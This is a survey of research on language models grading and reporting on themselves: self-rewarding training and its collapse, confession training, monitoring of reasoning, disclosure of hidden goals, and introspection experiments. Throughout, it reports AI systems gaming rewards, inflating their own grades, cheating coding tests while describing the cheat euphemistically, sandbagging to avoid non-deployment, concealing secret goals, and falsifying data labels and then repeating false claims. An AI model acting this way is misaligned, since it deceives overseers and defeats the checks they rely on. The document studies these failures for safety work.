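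*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, reinforcement learning contemplation, that replaces the pairs with a direct reward. A frozen copy of the original model judges whether each answer is correct, and a "yes" gives a reward of 1. For summaries and translations, the copy scores each output from 1 to 10. On 12 reasoning tasks, this training raised the average accuracy of a model with 780 million parameters from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training on the true answers raised it to 43.9%, so the model's own verdicts produced nearly half the gain that labels did. Without any training, a vote among 40 of the model's answers scored 35.5%.

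*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels and adds self-judgement. The model answers multiple-choice questions about recordings, and with labels alone, a lucky guess earns as much reward as careful listening. The model therefore writes eight chains of reasoning for each question. A copy of the model, which hears the same recording, compares each chain with the other seven, and the share of comparisons a chain wins becomes an extra reward. Accuracy on the main test rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. That is a gain of 15 questions in 1,000, with one training run for each method, so it is weak evidence on its own. Accuracy on three other tests also rose, by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

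### Confidence and agreement as rewards

The confidence signals that help a system decide when to withhold an answer can also serve as rewards, so the loop doesn't need a grading prompt. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question several times, the most common answer is used as the correct label, and every sample that matches it gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model for assigning high probability to its own words. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, the reward is the log probability the model assigns to its response.

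He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards eventually concentrate probability on the answers the model already favoured. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under majority voting, the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

### How much the loop can gain

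Suppose the majority answer has probability $p$. If training fully optimised the majority-vote reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the previous model, He and colleagues show that the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p},\qquad k=e^{1/\beta}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $k$. Real updates move only part of the way.

As an example, let $k$ be 2 and take 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one popular wrong answer 50% of the time, and assorted wrong answers otherwise. If the vote always picks the likeliest answer, the percentages change as follows:

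| Round | Right answer, first 60 | Right answer, other 40 | Popular error, other 40 | Overall accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 50 | 48 | 56 |
| 1 | 75 | 20 | 67 | 53 | 72 |
| 2 | 86 | 12 | 80 | 56 | 83 |
| 3 | 92 | 7 | 89 | 58 | 91 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

Training can raise accuracy to at most 60%, the share of questions on which the untrained model's most likely answer is right. A vote among many samples from the untrained model would already score 60%, so training lets the model match that score with a single answer. On the other 40% of questions, the model almost stops giving the right answer and becomes confident in the wrong one. The reward can't be used to detect this because it rises on both groups of questions.

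A separate judgement can raise the limit. If the model recognises the right answer to one of those 40 questions when it checks, the same update raises that answer's probability from 30% to 46% in the first round. The limit becomes the share of questions on which the judge ranks the right answer first, so the loop depends on the generation-verification gap.

He et al. tested the sharpening account by training a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

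Training on any one of six problems whose rewarded answer was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Some of the early gain must therefore come from something other than learning correct answers. He et al. mention one explanation from earlier work, which is that the model learns the expected output format. This may also help explain a result from Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter base model with its own probability of saying "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on true answers. Because the gain was so large and the run so short, the training probably brought out an ability the model already had.

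### Length and repetition

Judges tend to prefer long answers, so a self-rewarding model learns to write longer ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had to add a length control for this reason. Rewarding the probability of the whole response instead made answers too short, since every extra token lowers that probability (He et al.). Rewards based on average uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, degraded more slowly.

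### One answer for every problem

In the extreme, majority-vote training produces a model that gives the same answer to every problem, which earns a perfect reward because its answers always agree. He et al. found that over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but with 512 or more, the reward consistently rose while accuracy fell.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more data could make training less safe. In a simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$ are $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$. Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, while $v$ is a habit that all the problems share, such as a preference for a certain number. If $p$ is the probability of the first answer, a vote among three samples pushes the log-odds by $F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$ on average. With a learning rate of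 $\eta$, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all the problems.

The first term pushes each problem towards its own favoured answer. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often, but the second term, the push from the shared habit, does not. If half the problems lean each way, their effects on the habit cancel out. But if chance gives one answer a slight lead, every undecided problem shifts towards it and the next votes strengthen the lead. A problem stops amplifying the habit once its favoured answer exceeds about 79% probability. With more problems, each takes longer to reach that point, so the habit has more time to grow.

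In Ding's simulations, collapse began at roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^\star/F(a)\right]},$$

where $a$ is the initial log-odds of the favoured answer and $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. For a coupling $\lambda$ of 0.1, the formula gives about 500 problems if the favoured answers start at 62% and about 4,500 if they start at 73%. Above 79%, no number of problems causes collapse in this model.

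Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than forecasting collapse every time. Rewarding variety among the answers stopped the drift to a single answer, but another shared pattern then became dominant and accuracy still suffered.

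### More convincing errors

A model can also learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this with an answer key hidden from the judge. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems with its reasoning suppressed, which kept accuracy low, and judged its own answers. After two rounds of DPO on these verdicts, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the key instead, acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points, so the self-assigned reward caused the inflation.

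Other models also accepted the new errors. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, any of which could veto an answer, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Length would have been an unreliable warning sign, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average with Qwen, while a Gemma model's outputs became longer. Verdicts were inflated in three of the five Gemma runs.

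The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate. At 20% accuracy, the gap could be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was nine points. Training a model on its own verdicts is riskiest on problems it usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where more training would be most useful.

### Inflated grades

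In these experiments, the model could earn more reward only by changing its answers. If training also reinforces the grade, the model can give itself full marks. Africa and Ting tested this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). "Wireheading" means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. Each model produced an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside score set the reward.

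On news summaries, which the researchers scored by word overlap with a reference, the Llama model's self-assigned reward reached about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. A model trained on the overlap score instead reached a true score of about 0.20. The average self-assigned grade exceeded the true score by 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't affect the reward, so ordinary overconfidence accounts for much of the inflation. Models can sometimes learn the task despite the incentive to inflate their grades, as Mistral-7B did when it reached 75% on simple arithmetic while still overrating itself.

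### When decline sets in

The experiments declined at very different points:

| Experiment | Reward | Point of decline |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B base model | Majority vote | By step 40 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority vote | By step 200 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B base model, most stable settings | Majority vote | Around step 1,000, after about four passes through the data |
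| Zhou, Qwen3-4B | Own accept or reject verdicts | Verdicts inflated within two rounds, with accuracy flat |
| Africa and Ting, Llama-3.1-8B | Own grade | Within 500 rounds |
| Rentschler and Roberts, Qwen3-4B base model | Own probability of "Yes" | After accuracy had levelled off above 90% |

He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The starting model mattered more than these settings. A Qwen model of similar size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse during its run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing under majority-vote training also tended to gain more from training on true answers.

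### Frozen and moving judges

A judge that changes with the model might improve along with it, while a frozen one may fall behind. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a stagnant judge as a cause of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task better. But a changing judge can give the same answer different rewards at different times, so the model has to learn from a standard that keeps changing.

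Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared a frozen judge with one that changed during training. A Llama model wrote down what each of its answers lacked, and a program turned the comments into ratings. The trained model won 52.0% of comparisons with the original when the frozen original was the judge in training, 51.3% when the current model was the judge, and 49.9% when the ratings were random. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so these results don't show that either judge was better than the other or better than random ratings. Stranges and Yang offer the shifting target as a hypothesis. Rentschler and Roberts also found little difference between a frozen judge and one that changed with the generator.

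*AudioRSI* replaces its critic with the current model every 200 steps, provided that the model's accuracy on labelled questions hasn't fallen. Replacing it every 50 steps gave 74.6% accuracy, every 200 gave 76.1%, and every 1,000 gave 75.1%. These results fit the idea that a critic can be replaced too often or too rarely, but each figure comes from a single run, and the differences are small.

A generator can still exploit a frozen judge. When Zhou had the original Qwen3-4B judge the trained model's wrong answers, it accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% before training. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy peak and then fall with two frozen judges from other model families. A frozen judge misses the same kinds of errors throughout training, which gives the generator time to learn to produce them.

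### What delays or prevents the decline

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had learned to produce formulas that most of the judges accepted. The formulas that worked on a single judge included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

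Making the judge solve the problem first worked much better in Zhou's experiments. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer from the start. In another test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and a match earned the reward. Over two rounds of training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the generator's accuracy hardly changed. The judge could also solve 93% of these problems, while the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. A judge that can't solve the problems gains nothing from this method. On programming tasks, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

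Training a model on its own verdicts is also more robust when checking involves a real calculation. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, using the model's own check as the reward. The reward became less accurate around step 200 as the generator began to exploit the check, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. However, the base model needed a suitable checking prompt and failed with a different one.

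Early stopping keeps the initial gains, but the developer needs some labelled questions to see when accuracy starts to fall, because the model's own reward keeps rising even then. The developer can also use a few labels in the training itself. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer for a fraction of the training questions. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable through the extended run, and with 1% it fell only slightly. They tested this only on school mathematics, where a known answer settles whether a solution is right.

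## Training a model to report its own failures

When a model's grade for its own answer sets its reward, the model can learn to give itself full marks. A developer can instead reward the model for reporting honestly on its answer, even when the report is unflattering. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in December 2025 with confessions, in which a model reports where its answer fell short. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method a proof of concept.

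### How confession training works

1. The model answers a request in the usual way.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessments are accurate and the uncertainties are covered.
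5. This score affects only the training of the confession. The answer keeps its own reward, whatever the model admits.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. The opening sentence has 11 words in OpenAI's English translation. In its confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as asked but had not met the word counts.

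The reward model has no label showing whether the answer complied, so it relies on the evidence in the confession. OpenAI can therefore add confession training to any reinforcement learning task, including those without a reference answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model had to confess in about a quarter of the training cases.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, an accurate self-assigned grade adds to the reward for the whole response, so a deliberately bad proof can still earn some reward. Confession training removes that incentive because an easy admission adds nothing to the answer's reward. But the same weights produce the answer and the confession, so honesty training could still change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that the system switches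 off while the model answers.

### Why honesty might earn more

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a coding task's tests with a genuine solution and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick, so cheating earns more reward. If a confession denying the trick would also fool the confession's judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as that judge confirms it more than half the time.

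If the judge accepts a false denial with probability $f$ and an honest admission with probability $v$, honesty has the higher expected reward whenever $v>f$. The judge can therefore be fairly easy to fool, as long as it accepts honest admissions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues expect $v$ to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so. The judge also only has to check whether a named fault is real, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does.

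The argument assumes that the model knows it failed. The calculation changes if the model is unsure. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true reports, 50% of false denials and 30% of false admissions. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being faulty, admitting failure earns more on average than claiming success only when

$$0.9q+0.3(1-q)>0.5q+0.9(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>0.6.$$

With these figures, a model that estimates a 55% chance of failure does better by claiming success. It can mention its doubt in the section on uncertainties, but whether it does depends on how the judge rewards that section.

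Models usually seem to recognise their own deliberate failures. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding agents that cheated, and in nearly every case the agent recognised in its written reasoning that it was going against its instructions. Their reports to the user varied widely by model. Many agents used neutral phrases such as "compatibility value" for code that handled a test as a special case, without admitting that it broke the specification. Honesty training could lead these agents to report more of what they already recognise.

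Confessions can miss honest mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or errors the model hadn't noticed. If the agent that wrote the faulty authentication patch had been as confident as the agent that rated it at 92%, it could honestly have reported no failure. A confession is therefore a poor substitute for a test or a good confidence score.

### How often the model confessed

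*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research from deeplearning.ai, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. The evaluations covered following instructions, resisting attempts to get round the model's rules, and giving accurate answers. They also included an impossible task, writing a script that runs in essentially zero seconds.

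In OpenAI's main result, the model failed to comply and then did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model fails. A model that failed 4% of the time would have a slightly better figure even if it never confessed.

The results of the five hallucination tests allow a closer look. They give these shares of all responses:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
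|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations, and about 22% of its confessions were false. A system that sent every confessed answer to a human reviewer would catch most hallucinations, but more than a fifth of the reviews would be unnecessary.

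### A judge that the model could fool

Joglekar and colleagues tested the argument about rewards by using a weak OpenAI model to judge both the answers and the confessions in the word-count task. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with labels like "(12)". As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also accurate when the answer did comply, so the model hadn't simply learned to admit failure every time.

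This is good evidence that a judge too weak to find a fault can still confirm it when a confession describes it. But the evidence comes from one task, with a fault that is easy to state and check. A stricter test would repeat the training without the confession reward, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it.

An independent reproduction by abhishuoza used Qwen3-8B and replaced the confession judge with a program that counts words. The prompt had to tell the model to add the word counts, because a model of this size didn't learn to do so in training. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps. They stayed honest when the system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against the model. But when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

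The same experiments suggest that many false confessions occur because the model doesn't check its output. In models without confession training, a prompt that made them number every word before confessing removed most of the errors.

### What the training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. A separate judge sorted them into five groups, depending on whether the model:

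- admitted that the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective;
- mentioned the behaviour without connecting it to a failed objective;
- discussed it but was unsure whether it had happened;
- did not mention it;
- denied it.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, clear admissions became more common, mainly replacing unsure ones. The model seems to have become more thorough rather than switched from lying to telling the truth. The evaluations included incentives to misbehave in the answer, but they don't seem to have included much incentive to lie about it afterwards.

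After training, results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, with fewer confessions counting as clear admissions. The evaluation tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the confessions that didn't count and found that, in most of them, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

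This may be because the judge can confirm that an answer is wrong but has less evidence of why the model gave it. Training would then reward the model more reliably for admitting a wrong answer than for admitting its motive. Developers need to know the motive to tell sandbagging from a lack of ability.

### Confessions and written reasoning

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Training directly rewards honesty in a confession but not in this reasoning, which only has to help the model with the task.

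Barak and colleagues compared how well a monitor does with a model's confession and with its reasoning. They used g-mean², which multiplies the share of cases a monitor correctly flags by the share it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession raised the score. The tests didn't suit confessions perfectly, because many check whether a monitor can tell that a hint or bias influenced an answer, and an influenced answer doesn't necessarily break an instruction. Barak and colleagues suggest that reward hacking would be a better comparison.

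Reading a model's reasoning has serious weaknesses as a way to catch it exploiting faulty rewards. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on such rewards exploited them at least 59% of the time on coding and at least 93% on two other kinds of task. A monitor that read their reasoning never scored above 0.34 on g-mean². It scored only about 0.1 higher on average than a much weaker monitor, so a stronger monitor may not be enough. These results are a reason to compare this method with confessions, though they don't show that confessions would do better.

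The same concern applies to recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It can also do more without writing any reasoning. Confessions may be less affected, because OpenAI found that they remained effective when GPT-5 Thinking answered without written reasoning. They may also benefit from the model's access to its own internal states, though Barak and colleagues have not measured by how much.

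However, a confession is limited by the questions in its format. Suppose an agent copies customer records to an outside server while fixing a bug. If neither the agent nor the judge identifies data protection as an objective, the confession could be accurate on every point it lists and still omit the copying. The agent's reasoning might mention the copying in passing. In a 2026 study of lie detectors, Anthropic similarly points out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

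### Disclosing hidden objectives

A model that is hiding a goal has a stronger reason to lie than one that has miscounted some words. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 disclose hidden goals by training it on simple factual questions. They wrote 385 high-school-level questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The model learned to give each answer and then say honestly whether it was true.

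Li and colleagues instructed the model to do an ordinary task while pursuing a second goal that it had to keep secret. As a tutor, for example, it had to get the user to reveal an email address. When they asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions in at most 1% of the runs without a secret goal. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the goal.

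The trained model may have made some of these admissions because it had become less obedient to system instructions, one of which told it to keep the goal secret. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that weaker obedience was the main cause.

Training the model to give the wrong answers was essential. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained only the admissions, the model no longer revealed any details of its goals. But this part of the training also makes the model less accurate. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, found that the method left GPT-4.1 wrong on 43% of factual questions it had previously answered correctly.

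Chaurasia and colleagues then tried using the model's natural mistakes. This reduced the error rate to 11%, close to the original model's 9% on a repeat test, but the honesty no longer carried over well. They told the models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, then compared how often each confessed when the answer was wrong and when it was right. The difference was 48 points with supplied errors and 5 points with natural ones. They tested two explanations, but the results supported neither.

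In all these tests, the secret goal was in the prompt, where the model could reread it. A goal learned in training might be harder to report. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained a Llama model to follow coded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so. The model followed them 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. After honesty training like that in *Spilling the Beans*, it confessed 59% of the time but followed the instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of prompts with no hidden instruction.

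Ordinary chat examples erased the hidden behaviour just as thoroughly, which suggests that the test model was fragile and that the honesty training wasn't specifically to blame. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving identify a related problem: there is often no good evidence that a model trained to lie believes the opposite of what it says, which makes both successes and failures in lie detection hard to interpret. A rising confession rate therefore means little unless researchers also check that the model still does what it confesses to.

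### Reporting during the task

A model writes its confession after its answer. If the answer is text, the system can ask for the confession before releasing the answer, and withhold it if the model admits a failure. But if an agent has already deleted a database, its confession can only help with the repair.

*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models would report themselves while working on a task. The study gave four reasoning models tools for alerting an AI monitor or a person, and tasks designed to tempt them into misbehaving, such as a problem with an apparently leaked answer. GPT-5 judged which runs contained misbehaviour that warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the warranted cases. Requiring them to use a tool produced many more reports, but the extra reports were about minor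 faults or runs with nothing to report.

No model reported a fault as highly severe. This partly reflects how the models rated themselves, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported one case as minor that the judge considered highly severe. Training may improve self-reporting. According to Golchin and Wetter, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught agents to call a reporting tool when they schemed, which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

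### Use in released models

Developers may want to train away the faults that confessions reveal. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this would favour models that hide their faults as well as honest models that have fewer. Confessions can guide an investigation or a change to the training tasks, but penalising a model for what it admits would undo the separation of rewards that the method depends on.

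It is unclear whether OpenAI has trained any released model to confess. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still planned to test the method at a larger scale. The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September, calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning, such as monitoring its activations or training it to be easier to monitor.

The card also describes a case in which asking the model did not always reveal what it had done. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In reply to some follow-up questions, the model repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

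## Whether self-reports reflect what happened inside the model

When GPT-6 Astra repeated its false claims about the data labels, it may have been hiding what it had done. Or it may have been relying on its earlier statements, as an outsider would, with no separate access to what had caused them. A self-report adds something to an outsider's opinion only if it depends on information the outsider lacks. Philosophers call access to such information "privileged access."

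A model's report can easily seem to reflect its internal state when it only follows the style of the text, as experiments on sampling temperature show. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) added an outside observer to the test. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts, a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and a different model that saw the same request and sentence judged the temperature just as accurately.

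*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than any process available to an outsider using the same amount of computation.

### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state has to meet:

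| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have. |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would be too. | A model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to. |
| Internality | The state influences the description directly, and not through text the model has already written. | A model infers from its odd earlier replies that someone has got round its rules. |
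| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state of its own, and the report draws on that. | A model with an artificial urge to say "love" completes "I am thinking about" with "love". |

The last condition is the hardest to test. In the "love" example, the report is true and depends on the internal state, but the model could have produced the word without first recognising that state. Lindsey tests for this recognition indirectly, with questions that the model can't answer just by expressing the state. The experiments don't directly show a metacognitive representation, which Lindsey calls an important limitation.

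A researcher needs to know a model's internal state to check its report of that state, and the surest way to know the state is to create it. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a concept vector, a pattern that represents bread. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads something else inserts the concept without changing any text.

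### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey used this method to study how a model decides whether an output is its own:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to say which word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the reply with a random word, such as "bread". Developers call this prefilling.
3. In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. The model usually calls it an accident.
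4. In another run with the same text, the researcher adds the concept vector for "bread" to the activations over the original sentence, before the reply. The model is now more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invents a reason why the word came to mind.

The text of the two conversations is identical up to the final answer, so the change in the answer must come from the earlier activations.

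Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting an unrelated concept reduced disavowals less than inserting the matching one, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Inserting the matching concept after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check whether the insertion had overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, which Anthropic has since replaced. The scoring was somewhat generous, because an answer counted as acceptance even if the model claimed the word and then backed away from its explanation.

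Lindsey concludes that the model compares the word in its reply with activations from before the reply, which hold something like a plan, rather than only working out afresh what it would have said. This is probably the best evidence that a model's verdict on its own output can use information hidden from a reader. But the comparison checks whether the model wrote the output, not whether the output is good, so a coding agent that planned a faulty patch and then wrote it would find that the patch matched its plan perfectly.

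The model's explanations also call for caution, because it invented reasons for a word that the researcher had supplied. A verdict can depend on an internal state even when the explanation given for it is made up.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) inserted statements that went against a model's preferences into its earlier turns. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of them as foreign, with no false positives. Models also often returned to their usual position without mentioning that the text wasn't theirs. Style mismatches mainly affected whether models flagged the text, and preference mismatches mainly affected whether they returned to their usual position.

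An outsider who knew the model's style could notice some of the same cues, such as abrupt changes of style and phrasing the model wouldn't naturally choose. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), another study of whether models recognise their own text, prompts the model to look for both. A correct verdict on such a prompt is therefore weaker evidence that the model has access to its own internal states than a verdict that changes while the text stays the same.

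### Noticing an inserted concept

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and insertion strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

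They failed in most trials. When "ocean" was inserted, for instance, the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful answers often contained details that nobody could verify, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". The experiment supports only the detection and the name of the concept.

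Inserting a concept might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this by inserting the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. Small models seem to have this problem, however. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, insertion raised the score for "yes" on a factual question almost exactly as much as on the question about insertion (a correlation of 0.999). On measures that avoid this problem, models with at least 2 to 3 billion parameters showed some introspective ability, while those with 1 billion did no better than chance.

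### What researchers found in open models

Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, so much of the later work uses open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, repeated the detection test with 500 concepts. Gemma 3 27B detected a modest share of them and gave no false alarms. The ability appeared late in training. The base version, which had only been through pretraining, reported detecting something in about 40% of trials whether or not a concept had been inserted. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B have released copies of the model from each stage of training, and these show that it learned to tell the two cases apart from DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and not from fine-tuning on example answers. The topic of the pairs had little effect on whether it learned this.

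The same study traced part of the mechanism. Soon after the insertion, some activation patterns respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later patterns that otherwise push the answer towards "no". Naming the concept depends largely on other layers, so a model can correctly report that something has changed and still name the wrong concept.

Much of the failure to report seems to come from that default "no". When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection of concepts outside the training set by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise describes fine-tuned models that detect new concepts very reliably. But training may also give the model a new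 ability, so the training results don't by themselves show what the untrained model could detect.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could report on an earlier internal state. They inserted a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one exchange and stopped the insertion before asking about it, so any trace of the concept had to come from stored activations, as in the experiment with the disowned word. When they simply asked the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an insertion and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% after an insertion and 0.8% without one.

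After Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inserted a concept, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the output but fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so the information was present but mostly didn't reach the answer. They could also tell which of nine concepts they had inserted with much better than chance accuracy, although the model never identified cats or bread.

Two details make these results harder to interpret. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text, so understanding the mechanism can't be essential. The explanation that helped the Qwen model also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A developer who relied on such reports would have to test the exact wording on the model in use.

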